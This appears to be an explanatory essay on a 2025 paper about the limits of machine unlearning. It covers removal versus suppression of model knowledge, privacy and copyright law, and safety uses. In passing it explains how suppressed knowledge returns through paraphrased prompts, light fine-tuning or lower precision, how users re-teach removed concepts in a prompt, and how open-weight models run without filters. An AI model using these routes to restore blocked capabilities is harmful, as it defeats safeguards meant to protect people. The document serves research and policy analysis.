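# Martin Pawelczyk and the paper "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think"

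## Who wrote the paper, and how Pawelczyk is connected to it

Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues wrote *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2025), a paper on the limits of machine unlearning. Unlearning methods aim to make a trained AI model behave as if it had not learned certain data, or to stop it producing certain content. Martin Pawelczyk, a computer scientist at the University of Vienna, also works on unlearning but did not co-write the paper.

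No version of the paper lists Pawelczyk as an author, and neither does the earlier workshop poster from July 2024, which had 18 authors. The team posted the paper in December 2024 with 35 authors. Kevin Klyman and Pamela Samuelson joined for the October 2025 revision, bringing the total to 37, and the same 37 are listed in the proceedings of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Pawelczyk's closest tie to the paper is Seth Neel, who is on all of these author lists and who advised Pawelczyk when he was a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard.

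### Where unlearning comes from

A machine-learning model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Training sets these parameters. An algorithm gives the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap. It repeats this with many examples. Once training ends, the model no longer needs the examples, and all that remains of them is their effect on the parameters.

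This makes a model very different from a database. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", an example that Cooper and colleagues use. In a database, the number sits in a row that someone can find and delete, then check that it is gone. In a model, the sentence has slightly shifted many parameters, which other sentences also shifted before and after it. Nobody can identify the part that holds Susan's number, so nobody can cleanly remove it. The training dataset, however, is a collection of records, so an engineer can delete Susan's sentence from it and train a new model from scratch. The sentence then cannot have affected the new model's parameters. For today's largest models, this is often prohibitively expensive, and it discards the work that went into the old model.

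The pressure to delete things from models came from privacy law. The European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, and it took effect in 2018. Article 17 gives people a "right to erasure", or right to be forgotten, which lets them demand that a company delete their personal data, with some exceptions. Machine-learning researchers have often read the article as also covering any model trained on that data. On that reading, one person's request could force a company to scrap or retrain a model built from the data of thousands of others. A company could batch requests, as Cooper and colleagues point out, but it might still have to retrain the same model many times. Unlearning research took off as a search for a method that takes less computation than retraining.

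It is far from settled that the law requires any of this, and Cooper and colleagues describe the application of Article 17 to models as very much open to debate. *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) traces the use of the right to be forgotten as a motive for unlearning to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. It notes that later work has questioned this motive, and cites the Cooper paper for the doubt that unlearning can ever fully satisfy the right. The technical idea is older than the law. More than two decades ago, Cauwenberghs and Poggio studied how to remove examples from a support vector machine, an early kind of classifier, under the name "decremental learning".

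The forget set is the set of training examples whose influence researchers want to remove. Georgiev, Park and colleagues, a group that includes Neel, write S for the full training dataset, F for the forget set within it, and θ(S) for the model trained on S. Retraining from scratch on everything in S except F gives the model θ(S ∖ F). Approximate unlearning tries to get from θ(S) to θ(S ∖ F) with much less computation than retraining, so the retrained model is the standard for judging the result. Wichert and Sikdar, in *Rethinking Evaluation Methods for Machine Unlearning*, describe the aim as a model that behaves as closely as possible to the retrained one.

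People began to want more from unlearning when models that generate text and images arrived. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) lists stale knowledge, copyrighted material, dangerous capabilities and misinformation alongside private data as things people hope to edit away. Liu also co-wrote the Cooper paper, whose main criticism is that this wider use of the word conflates two goals, removing data from a model and suppressing its output.

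The literature on machine unlearning has grown very fast. Cooper and colleagues searched arXiv, the server on which computer scientists post papers, for words beginning with "unlearn" and for "model forgetting". By 4 December 2024 they had found 810 matches, the oldest from 1997. Only three were from 2017, while 428 were from 2024, more than from all earlier years combined. They call this evidence cursory, and the search may well have included some papers on other subjects, but a few of those would hardly change the trend. Of the 790 papers posted since 2016, 106 mention the GDPR or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts, all of them from 2020 or later. More may mention them in the full text, which Cooper and colleagues did not search for those terms.

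### How the paper came about

The paper grew out of GenLaw, a series of meetings on generative AI and law that Cooper and Lee help to run. The authors say in their acknowledgements that the collaboration began with conversations about unlearning among the organisers of GenLaw DC, a workshop on evaluating generative-AI systems. The workshop's hosts included a Georgetown law and technology institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group.

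The paper almost certainly first appeared in public as a poster by Cooper, Choquette Choo and colleagues, *Relearning what success means for machine unlearning*. The poster is in the programme that Lee, Cooper and colleagues (2024) put together for the *2nd Workshop on Generative AI and Law (GenLaw ’24)*, held at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna in July 2024. All 18 of the poster's authors except Lama Ahmad later signed the full paper. The poster's abstract proposes to break the problem down by "identifying unlearning targets", and the December 2024 version of the paper has a section that does this. The authors also thank the workshop's reviewers and attendees for comments on earlier versions. Two of the authors, Jagielski and Filippova (2024), gave an invited talk at the workshop on the same day, titled *Machine Unlearning*.

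The full paper of December 2024 had the subtitle "Lessons for Generative AI Policy, Research, and Practice", and Microsoft Research lists it as a technical report. In the 2025 revision, the authors dropped "Practice" from the subtitle, and Samuelson, a Berkeley law professor they had thanked in 2024 for discussion and feedback, became an author. They also moved their definitions of unlearning targets into an appendix and added a fifth item, that unlearning can have unintended consequences, to their list of mismatches between the aims of unlearning and its methods. NeurIPS 2025 accepted the paper to its Position Paper Track, which is for papers that argue a case, and gave it an oral presentation, which only a small share of papers get. The October 2025 text is a longer version of the one in the proceedings.

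The team was deliberately large. Cooper and colleagues write that the subject needs expertise in machine learning, law and policy, and that they recruited people from each field and included elementary background so that readers from all three could follow. The lawyers include Mark Lemley and Daniel Ho of Stanford, James Grimmelmann of Cornell and Amy Cyphert of West Virginia University. The paper is sceptical of unlearning, and several of its technical authors have built unlearning methods themselves. Neel published one in 2020, and Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou of Google DeepMind helped develop another in 2023.

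The authors' affiliations are also a reason for some caution. Eighteen of the 37 list Google, Google DeepMind or Microsoft Research, companies that train large models and would have to comply with whatever deletion rules regulators adopt. The paper advises regulators to expect reasonable efforts rather than perfect results, which suits these companies. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and the technical argument can be judged separately, but a reader from a regulator's office would want to know about the affiliations.

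### Pawelczyk's links to the paper

Pawelczyk studied economics and statistics in Cologne, Montreal, Edinburgh and London before moving into computer science, according to the University of Vienna's *Pawelczyk, Martin* page. He did his doctorate at Tübingen from 2018 to 2023, with a research fellowship at Harvard from 2021, and stayed at Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow until 2025. In February 2026 he started as a tenure-track professor of Responsible Computing in Vienna.

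Pawelczyk says on his website that Himabindu Lakkaraju and Neel were his postdoctoral advisers at Harvard. Neel coauthored both of Pawelczyk's papers on unlearning, and nobody else from the Cooper team coauthored either one. Pawelczyk and Neel also had a paper together at NeurIPS 2025, where the Cooper paper appeared. It was on a separate subject, how to verify claims about which training data influenced a model.

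One of those two papers, "In-Context Unlearning" by Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju, is in the Cooper paper's bibliography, as reference 106 in the 2024 version and 114 in the 2025 version. It describes a method that acts through a model's input text without changing its parameters. Cooper and colleagues cite it in two places, but their own argument doesn't depend on its results. In their background section, it is one of seven examples of research that takes Article 17 to cover trained models, a reading they consider debatable. They also cite it in a note on methods that steer a model by adding text to its prompt, which they write "may or may not work in practice; they are generally imprecise".

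Pawelczyk's other unlearning paper was one of six spotlight presentations at the Vienna workshop where the Cooper team presented their poster. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Sekhari and colleagues (2024) reported that existing methods did not undo the effects of training examples that an attacker had tampered with. Grimmelmann (2024) followed the workshop online and summarised the talk on his blog that day, in *GenLaw 2024*, so at least one of Neel's co-authors on the Cooper paper knew of the result months before December. Yet the bibliography of the December 2024 version does not include Pawelczyk's paper. His experiments can therefore serve as a separate test of claims like those in the Cooper paper, though not a fully independent one, because Neel co-authored both papers.

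Neither version of the paper names Pawelczyk in its acknowledgements. The 2024 version thanks seven people individually and the workshop's attendees as a group. That group presumably includes him, but being thanked as an attendee doesn't make him an author. His website lists both unlearning papers among his selected publications, but not the Cooper paper. The omission is weak evidence because the list is selective, but the author lists are already clear.

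## Why removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals

Cooper and colleagues define machine unlearning as covering both removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely or blocks them, whether or not the information remains in the parameters. They argue that neither can replace the other, and that some of what people want from unlearning can't be achieved by either.

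### Three kinds of information

Observed information is data shown directly to the model during training. For example, it can be just Susan's phone number, the whole sentence that contains it, or every training example that mentions Susan.

Latent information is not in the training data, but someone can derive it from patterns the model learned. Suppose the training data includes one example about Carlos going to Susan's house for a birthday party this Thursday and another about Susan living in Philadelphia. The model may then be able to generate the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no example contains it. The statement could also be false, since Carlos might join the party by video call.

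Higher-order concepts are combinations of observed and latent information that form a coherent idea or skill, such as "Spiderman", "justice", Cubism or mathematical reasoning. Cooper and colleagues admit that the line between these concepts and latent information is somewhat arbitrary, because latent information ranges from simple deductions to complex abilities. Their argument depends little on where that line falls. An engineer can find observed information in the training dataset and delete it, but latent information and concepts form only during training, and in general nobody knows which examples produced them.

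### Removal

Retraining from scratch gives the firmest guarantee of removal, but it is often prohibitively expensive. The guarantee covers only the deleted examples. Deleting them may also weaken latent information that depended on them, but researchers don't understand that relationship well.

Structural removal gives the same guarantee with less computation by organising training in advance so that a deletion affects only part of the system. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced a well-known version called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). Choquette-Choo and Papernot co-wrote both this paper and the later Cooper paper. SISA splits the dataset into separate shards and trains one copy of the model on each, with no exchange of information between copies. Each copy receives its shard in slices, one after another, and the system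 saves the parameters before adding each new slice. When a user sends an input, the system combines the answers from all the copies.

Suppose Susan's sentence is in the fourth slice of one shard. The engineer restores the parameters that this copy had after its third slice, deletes the sentence and resumes training from there. The other copies never saw the sentence, so they stay as they are. With ten equal shards, the engineer retrains on at most a tenth of the data. Many researchers call this "exact unlearning". Cooper and colleagues avoid the term because it could suggest that the method exactly unlearns anything, even though it applies only to observed information.

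Developers have to choose structural removal before training begins, so they can't apply it to a finished model such as Meta's Llama 3. It is also still very expensive for models of that size, and each copy learns from only a fraction of the data, which is presumably a serious handicap for a language model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) points out that, in running services, retraining even one component means downtime. The paper adapts the modular idea to fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a finished model. This makes it more practical to delete fine-tuning data, but it can't remove the data the model was originally trained on.

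Some methods of approximate unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to resemble a retrained one, come with a mathematical guarantee. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so one dataset can produce many slightly different models, and the guarantee has to compare probabilities. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a standard definition that they take from earlier work by Neel and others. For every set R of possible models, it requires that

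Pr[retrained model ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model ∈ R] + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two procedures produce every model with the same probability. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Proving such a bound requires assumptions that large models don't meet. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adds random noise in an amount that depends on the example being deleted. When the training itself is noisy, it achieves a full certificate only for ridge regression, a simple linear model. One of its experiments kept a network's internal features fixed and trained only the last, linear layer. Non-linear training remains the main obstacle to certificates of this kind for deep networks, including all large language models.

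*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, by Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, proves part of the difficulty for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. For example, a "model" that stores only the largest number in its dataset will store 10 for both {1, 10} and {9, 10}. If someone asks to delete the 10, retraining gives 1 in the first case and 9 in the second, but a method that receives only the model and the deleted number cannot determine which is right. Storing the second-largest number as well would solve this case, but Radić and colleagues prove that supporting many deletion requests in the forget-only setting requires the model to memorise data. This is a problem for privacy because memorised data are the easiest to extract. The impossibility result does not rule out methods that can also use the remaining data or extra records from training.

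### Suppression

Most unlearning methods for generative AI aim to suppress outputs. They take less compute than retraining, and because they act on outputs, they can also target latent information and concepts, with varying success. None can guarantee that the model will never produce the unwanted content.

Some suppression methods change the model itself. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model becomes less likely to output that text. This can easily ruin the model's performance on other data, so developers usually add a second term to the loss, L = L_forget + λ·L_retain, where L_retain penalises damage on other data and λ sets its weight. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know", or edit it so it gives a different answer to a factual question.

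Researchers disagree about whether gradient ascent counts as removal or suppression. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in the survey *SoK*, sort methods by intention and list it under removal because it tries to undo training. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, class it as suppression because it works on output probabilities and doesn't guarantee a match with a retrained model. Their classification is closer to the Cooper paper, where even approximate removal comes with some guarantee about the data's influence. Ren and colleagues also review findings that many methods meant for removal may in practice behave like suppression.

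Filters leave the model unchanged. An input filter can stop a prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter can withhold an answer before the user sees it. Many filters are machine-learning models and make mistakes. They also work only where someone controls the whole system, so a person who downloads the parameters of an open model can run it without the filters.

Developers can also put instructions or examples in the prompt to steer the model away from certain content. Pawelczyk's in-context unlearning does this, and Ren and colleagues list it as suppression.

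### Five mismatches

Cooper and colleagues compare these methods with what people hope unlearning will do and find five mismatches, the last of which they added in 2025.

Mismatch 1 is that suppression cannot replace removal, because the influence of the data stays in the parameters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) formalizes this by dividing a language model into a backbone, which builds an internal representation of the text, and a decoder, which turns that representation into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can bring the information visible in the output close to zero. However, the amount left in the internal representation depends only on the backbone, and it has a lower bound above zero no matter how the decoder changes. A method that changed the backbone enough might leave less information behind, so the result doesn't rule out every method that changes a model's parameters.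 Yoon and colleagues also list experiments in which paraphrased questions, a little harmless further training, or merely storing the parameters at lower precision brought "forgotten" material back.

Removing observed information also doesn't guarantee that related outputs disappear (mismatch 2). Someone has to decide which examples to delete, and the same content may appear in places where nobody would look. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026), which shares a co-author, Sanmi Koyejo, with the Cooper paper, measured this for songs and books. In one training corpus, five-word matches cover 94.2% of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and 25-word matches still cover 56.4%, spread over at least 147 documents. Lines from the song also appear online in a Python file and a restaurant review. About 20% of a song by The Weeknd matches seven-word sequences in a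 corpus older than the song, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910. Jha and colleagues warn that such overlap doesn't prove that a particular document caused a particular output, but it does show that deleting the official lyrics page would leave much of a song's text in the corpus.

Even a perfect deletion would leave mismatch 3. A model's output depends on the prompt as well as the model's parameters, so controlling what is in the model doesn't control what comes out. In the Cooper paper's example, a developer deletes every record of a person called p₀ and retrains from scratch. The dataset still contains records of similar people who agreed to their use, and the model learns from these that, say, people of a certain age who take a certain medicine usually have a certain illness. A user then includes p₀'s age and medicine in a prompt, and the model infers that p₀ probably has the illness.

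The removal worked here, and no record of p₀ is left to delete. The health status is latent information, which the model derives by applying a pattern in its parameters to details from the prompt. Deleting the similar people's records might prevent the inference, but they haven't asked for that, and the model would lose a medical pattern with legitimate uses. Suppression fits this case better because a filter could block guesses about a named person's health, though imperfectly.

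*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had described a more general form of the problem. Language models can learn from a prompt without any change to their parameters, so a user can explain removed knowledge to the model, which may then perform roughly as well as the original did. The paper calls this "ununlearning", and it works even after exact removal. In the paper's toy example, a model knows a tiger as a big, striped cat. A developer can remove the concept of a tiger but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model also needs them to recognise a zebra. A user can then restore the concept with one sentence in the prompt. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and five of its nine authors also signed the Cooper paper, so it is hardly independent support. But the mechanism is an ordinary feature of language models, and anyone can check it by defining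 a made-up word in a prompt and asking the model to use it. It is harder to know how often this would restore a complicated skill, because the user has to supply whatever is missing, and for some skills that may be a lot.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) presents a method for unlearning a fact that a model could derive from other facts. The method maps those related facts, then selects a set of links to unlearn that breaks every path to the target while sparing unrelated knowledge. For a model to forget where Carlos will be on Thursday, it would also have to forget either the party or Susan's city. In experiments, forgetting was much deeper than with methods that treat facts in isolation. But the model also loses a fact that nobody may have objected to, and a user who knows that fact can still type it into the prompt.

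Mismatch 4 concerns how people use a model's outputs. People can put a harmless output to harmful use, and whether they do depends on their intentions and what else they know, which changes to the model's parameters or filters can't control. Cooper and colleagues compare generative AI to a personal computer, which people can use to commit fraud or to write a Broadway musical.

Mismatch 5 is that unlearning can damage things nobody wanted to change. Jha and colleagues tried to stop six models from reproducing 50 songs or books each, and counted the passages that a model could still continue word for word with a probability of at least 0.1%. When they chose the forget set by keyword search over one corpus, the count fell by an average of 21.4% for the requested works and 23.4% for works nobody had asked to suppress. Llama 3.1 8B lost more of the unrequested works, with falls of 28.9% and 51.2%,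 respectively. They then gave the unlearning algorithm the exact passages used in the test, which no real request would supply. This suppressed the requested text almost completely, but it also suppressed other works and, in some models, harmed general abilities.

### Which steps are forecasts

Retraining a model without certain examples guarantees only that those examples were absent from its training data. A filter acts after the model has produced its answer, so it removes nothing from the parameters. A user can also supply the deleted information in a prompt. These limits follow from how the methods work and do not depend on the current state of the technology. A single counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee that removing data will prevent an output. The next section discusses one, a model that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data contain no unlicensed pictures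 of him.

A method without a guarantee can still fail only rarely. A filter that lets through one bad answer in a million has no guarantee either, and it might be good enough for most purposes. Mismatches 1, 2 and 5 therefore don't settle whether a method works well enough in practice. That has to be tested, and the answer will differ between methods and uses.

The paper's weakest step is its advice to judges and policymakers that it is "unlikely that technical solutions for unlearning will improve significantly anytime soon". Cooper and colleagues offer no separate argument for this. The mismatches support a narrower claim, that unlearning alone will never fully achieve the aims of law and policy, because some of those aims concern prompts and human behaviour. They don't show that methods will stay as expensive or imprecise as they were in 2024. Developers could build structural removal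 into new models from the start, and cheaper computing would make retraining less expensive.

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. In 2026 researchers were still proving certificates for linear models, and Jha and colleagues found no strong suppression without substantial damage elsewhere in their tests. The method in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* is real progress on latent information. But two years is a short time, and I would not base a long-lived regulation on the forecast.

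### The dispute over the word

In a position paper at ICML 2026, Yoon and colleagues argue that removal and suppression shouldn't both be called unlearning. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, so that the resulting model is at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without that set. They would use other names for refusals, filters, editing and lowering the probability of certain outputs.

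Yoon and colleagues agree with the Cooper paper that removing data and suppressing outputs are different goals. Cooper and colleagues write that suppression methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, and compare them to alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as its developers intend. They still include suppression in their definition of unlearning because researchers and policymakers already use the word that way and the paper is about what those people expect. Yoon and colleagues object to that usage because researchers claim deletion in their papers but show only that a model stopped answering certain questions, which would also happen if it refused every question.

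The two papers differ more deeply over retraining. Cooper and colleagues put "gold standard" in quotation marks because a retrained model can still produce the unwanted content. Yoon and colleagues agree that it can, but reply that unlearning was never meant to prevent this. If the remaining data contain the same information, a correctly unlearned model should be able to use it. They also argue that the retraining standard can require removing general skills. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions it had no right to use, and the model becomes better at mathematics in general. Blocking those solutions leaves the wider skill in place. If a model retrained without them would lack that skill, proper unlearning has to remove it too, however useful it is.

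The two positions are compatible, since one is about what the word "unlearning" should mean and the other is about what people need. Yoon and colleagues' main text cites the Cooper paper only once, in passing, for the point that similar outputs can persist after deletion, and doesn't discuss its broader definition. They say they could accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers, such as "data unlearning", and tied each to a definite guarantee. This would be close to Cooper and colleagues' practice of separating removal from suppression.

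In a later paper, Triantafillou and colleagues propose almost the opposite vocabulary. The paper cites Yoon and colleagues as well as the Cooper paper, which Triantafillou co-wrote. It uses "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples, which Yoon and colleagues call "unlearning". "Unlearning" would instead mean removing a whole concept or behaviour, given some examples of it. The result would be compared with a model retrained without any example of the concept, including those missing from the forget set.

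This gives removing concepts a definite goal, which "Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think" describes as hard to specify. The goal still isn't easy to reach. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a behaviour, and they exclude general abilities that arise from many kinds of data. A model that met their standard could still relearn the concept from a prompt.

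The choice of words affects which tests count as evidence. Membership inference, which estimates whether a given example was in the training data, is a reasonable test of untraining. But a model could pass it for every example in the forget set and still retain knowledge of the dangerous subject those examples came from.

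## What the paper concludes for privacy, copyright and safety, and how it was received

The December 2024 version of the paper ends with four questions for anyone who proposes unlearning as a way to comply with a law or policy: whether removing certain data from the model is necessary, whether it would be sufficient, and the same two questions about suppressing certain outputs. Cooper and colleagues give an example for almost every answer.

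| Question | Yes or maybe | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is removal necessary? | Yes, for material that nobody may train on, such as child sexual abuse images or intimate images shared without consent | Personal data that a company may process in some jurisdictions but not others |
| Is removal sufficient? | Maybe, depending on what judges and policymakers find reasonable | Sexual deepfakes, which a model can produce from general patterns and a user's prompt |
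| Is suppression necessary? | Yes, for deepfakes and for outputs that resemble Spiderman or someone's real personal data | Cases where the main complaint is training on personal data without consent |
| Is suppression sufficient? | Maybe, again case by case | Harmful uses of outputs that are innocent in themselves |

Neither removing data nor filtering outputs is clearly sufficient, although the paper allows that removal may be enough for some deletion requests. Intimate images can require both. Where the law forbids training on real intimate images, the developer has to remove them, and a filter isn't enough. But a model retrained without them can still produce intimate images by combining what it learned from lawful pictures with a user's prompt, so the developer also needs a filter.

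"Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think" suggests that most people who call for unlearning probably care mainly about outputs, and that researchers who want to influence policy might do better to work on suppression. The paper's questions are good at exposing a method that doesn't fit its goal, but it leaves judges and policymakers to decide how much suppression is enough.

### Privacy

For people who object only to a company training on their data without consent, removing their data addresses the complaint. Cooper and colleagues think it may not matter if the model can still infer things about the person, as long as the inferences rest on data the company processed with proper consent.

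Deletion requests come with deadlines, however. California gives businesses 45 days to respond, extendable to 90. (The paper says business days, but the state's regulations count calendar days.) The GDPR allows one month, extendable by two more, as Hutson, Whitney and Conrad note in *Forget Me Not?* (*Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026). Retraining a large model for each request within these deadlines would be infeasible.

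Someone also has to decide which records a deletion request covers. Suppose a man asks a company to delete his pictures from the training data of an image generator. The company could delete only the pictures that show him alone, or also family photos, whose other subjects haven't asked for deletion, or even photos where he is in the background. Software that searches for his face will miss some of the pictures. Deletion laws tend to be written as if data belonged to a user account, but training examples usually aren't sorted by person.

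Regulators heard much of this directly from Cooper and Liu, two of the paper's authors. Both were among the four academic experts at a roundtable on unlearning that the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, held for data protection regulators from around the world on 17 July 2025. Gray and Smith (2025) summarise the discussion in *Technologist Roundtable*. They don't name the paper, but they list four of the paper's five mismatches, and their example of latent information, in which Lucy visits John in Washington, is clearly a version of Carlos's trip to Susan's party. They don't report the regulators' reactions separately, so their summary is evidence that the argument reached regulators, but not that regulators accepted it.

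The experts agreed that developers were not yet routinely using retraining or approximate unlearning to delete data. Most developers relied on suppression filters instead. Developers could save up deletion requests for the next scheduled retraining, but Gray and Smith report that removing a lot of data at once may make the model worse, and that as model families mature, companies may update an old model instead of training a new one from scratch. At least one expert was unhappy with relying on filters, because users can get round them, and argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs.

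The paper's main evidence on whether a filter can satisfy the right to erasure is a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court in a case between Google and CNIL, the French data protection authority. The court held that when Google grants a request to delist links, it must remove them from results for searches on the person's name, but only in the versions of its search engine for EU member states. It must also prevent users in the EU from reaching the links through such a search, or at least seriously discourage them. Cooper and colleagues take the ruling as a sign that suppression can sometimes satisfy the law even if the underlying data isn't deleted.

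The ruling is weaker support than that suggests. The court was deciding whether Google had to act worldwide, and the case concerned lists of search results, which are very different from a model's parameters. The paper concedes that the ruling doesn't directly concern generative AI. The ruling does support a narrower point, since a court that accepts "seriously discourage" as a standard is not demanding perfection.

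Hutson and colleagues read the law more strictly. They cite the Cooper paper throughout, thank three of its authors (Bogen, Cooper and Lee) for their guidance, and agree that unlearning is only a partial remedy. But they argue that filters and refusal training only hide personal data, so they can't by themselves meet a duty to erase it. They think that if a regulator reads that duty literally, only structural removal or a method with a mathematical certificate gives a defensible assurance.

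They propose combining methods and matching the remedy to the harm. A company would use the strongest available removal method for legally significant requests and add filters for everyday protection. For serious misuse, regulators can order a company to delete its models. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, did this in 2021 to the photo app Everalbum, which had built face-recognition models from users' photos. Destroying a whole model over a tiny share of its data could be excessive, so Hutson and colleagues suggest settlements that require a company to remove the data if feasible and delete the model if not. This would give companies a reason to build models from which data is easier to remove.

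The strong methods hardly exist for the models that cause most concern. Hutson and colleagues admit that unlearning for the largest models may be "more theoretical than practical". A company that runs one can only retrain it fully or use a filter, which Hutson and colleagues say doesn't meet the duty. They also describe a risk that the Cooper paper doesn't dwell on. Someone who has a model from before and after unlearning can compare the two and infer whose data the company removed, sometimes more reliably than from the old model alone.

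Other privacy goals, such as stopping a model from inferring someone's illness, call for suppression. Cooper and colleagues add that if a system has already stored such an inference, the operator may also have to delete that record. A filter may need to store the information it blocks. Facebook had this problem before generative AI, when it asked people to upload their own intimate images so that it could recognise and remove copies.

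### Copyright

US copyright protects an author's expression but not ideas or facts. A model's output can infringe without being an exact copy if it is "substantially similar" to protected expression. Courts decide this with subjective tests, and no formula works for every genre. A borrowed colour scheme may be a problem with one picture but not with another. Developers therefore can't give a filter a complete rule, and a filter that catches copies of one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of a different drawing.

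A filter can also block too much. If it blocks everything that looks like Spider-Man, it also blocks lawful parodies of him. US law allows "fair use" of protected works for some purposes, including parody and criticism. Whether a use is fair depends partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, which an AI system usually can't determine.

Removing works from the training data doesn't reliably prevent infringing outputs. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under certain conditions. Its training data contains no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse pictures, but it does include people's own photographs in which he appears, such as those taken at Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model can produce a figure that, according to Cooper and colleagues, a court could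 find substantially similar to the original.

The photographs include some of Mickey Mouse, so this counterexample doesn't show that a model can invent him from nothing. Deleting those photographs too would probably make the likeness worse, but the developer would first have to find them all, and would lose pictures that people had chosen to license.

Retraining is also unreliable evidence in copyright lawsuits. An artist who sues has to prove copying, and independent creation is a defence. The AI company might therefore retrain its model without her pictures and argue that, if it still produces similar images, her work wasn't the cause. Cooper and colleagues call this reasoning "tempting but incorrect", because the remaining data may include copies of her pictures or other works based on them. The artist can't easily rely on the opposite result either. If the retrained model produces something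 quite different, that may be chance, since two training runs on the same data can yield models that respond differently to the same prompt.

The objection about chance is the less fundamental of the two. An expert witness could train several models with the artist's work and several without it, then compare how often each group produces a similar picture. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, but possible in principle. The comparison wouldn't help with leftover copies, because both groups would be trained on them.

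The paper's copyright analysis deliberately leaves out whether a model's parameters can be a copy of a work. A good filter may be enough if only outputs infringe, but it would leave a copy in place if the parameters also count as one. US copyright law provides for the destruction of infringing articles, so the answer could decide whether a company can keep its model. The 2025 version notes that US courts had so far rejected the related but separate claim that models are derivative works, meaning new works based on older ones.

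### Safety

On safety, Cooper and colleagues disagree with the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Yoshua Bengio and others published in May 2024. According to that report, unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", such as those that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

The paper's main objection is that dangerous knowledge is rarely easy to separate from harmless knowledge. Some data are hazardous enough by themselves to delete, and the paper gives the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. But most of the concern is about "dual-use" knowledge, which can be used for both good and harm. Someone could derive formulas for toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, but removing all of high-school chemistry from a model would go much too far.

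Harm also depends on what the user already knows. Someone may have a recipe from another source and need the model only to explain a step or supply one detail that is harmless by itself. Either answer could pass for ordinary chemistry teaching. Even a model built to suggest new drugs can't determine which of its molecules are safe to take, so drug developers run laboratory experiments and trials.

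These arguments show that no one can promise unlearning will make a model safe, but the interim report claimed only that it can help. Cooper and colleagues accept that unlearning may make some unsafe outputs less likely, so their position is closer to the report's than it first appears. Safety policy often aims to keep dangerous tasks hard for people without expertise, and imperfect unlearning might contribute to that.

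How much unlearning contributes to safety is an empirical question, and a common test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), measures it poorly. WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A lower score after unlearning means the model gets fewer answers right, but it is little guide to what the model could do in a long exchange with a user who supplies the missing facts.

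### A method that removes more

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Bruce Lee (not Katherine Lee, who co-led the Cooper paper), Foote and colleagues show that developers can come closer to actually removing a skill. They don't cite the Cooper paper, but they start from the similar observation that most unlearning methods hide a skill, which a little further training brings back.

In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs on text in both languages. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained it on Korean again, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same English-only model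 learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers found the same pattern when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. This is unusually clear evidence that models with almost identical outputs can have very different parameters.

Researchers call this kind of imitation distillation, and companies already use it to make cheaper models. Lee and colleagues first suppress a skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the result into a fresh model, which learns the wanted behaviour and leaves most of the unwanted skill behind. To save computation, they also tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting afresh:

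θ_perturbed = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ_suppressed stands for the parameters after ordinary unlearning, N is random noise, β scales the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to replace. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and completely replaced when α and β are both 1. The damaged model then relearns the wanted behaviour by imitating the undamaged one. Higher values of α made the forgotten skill harder to recover, but repairing the model generally took more computation.

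At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It saves more labelling than compute, because developers have to label only 0.01% of the training data instead of sorting all of it.

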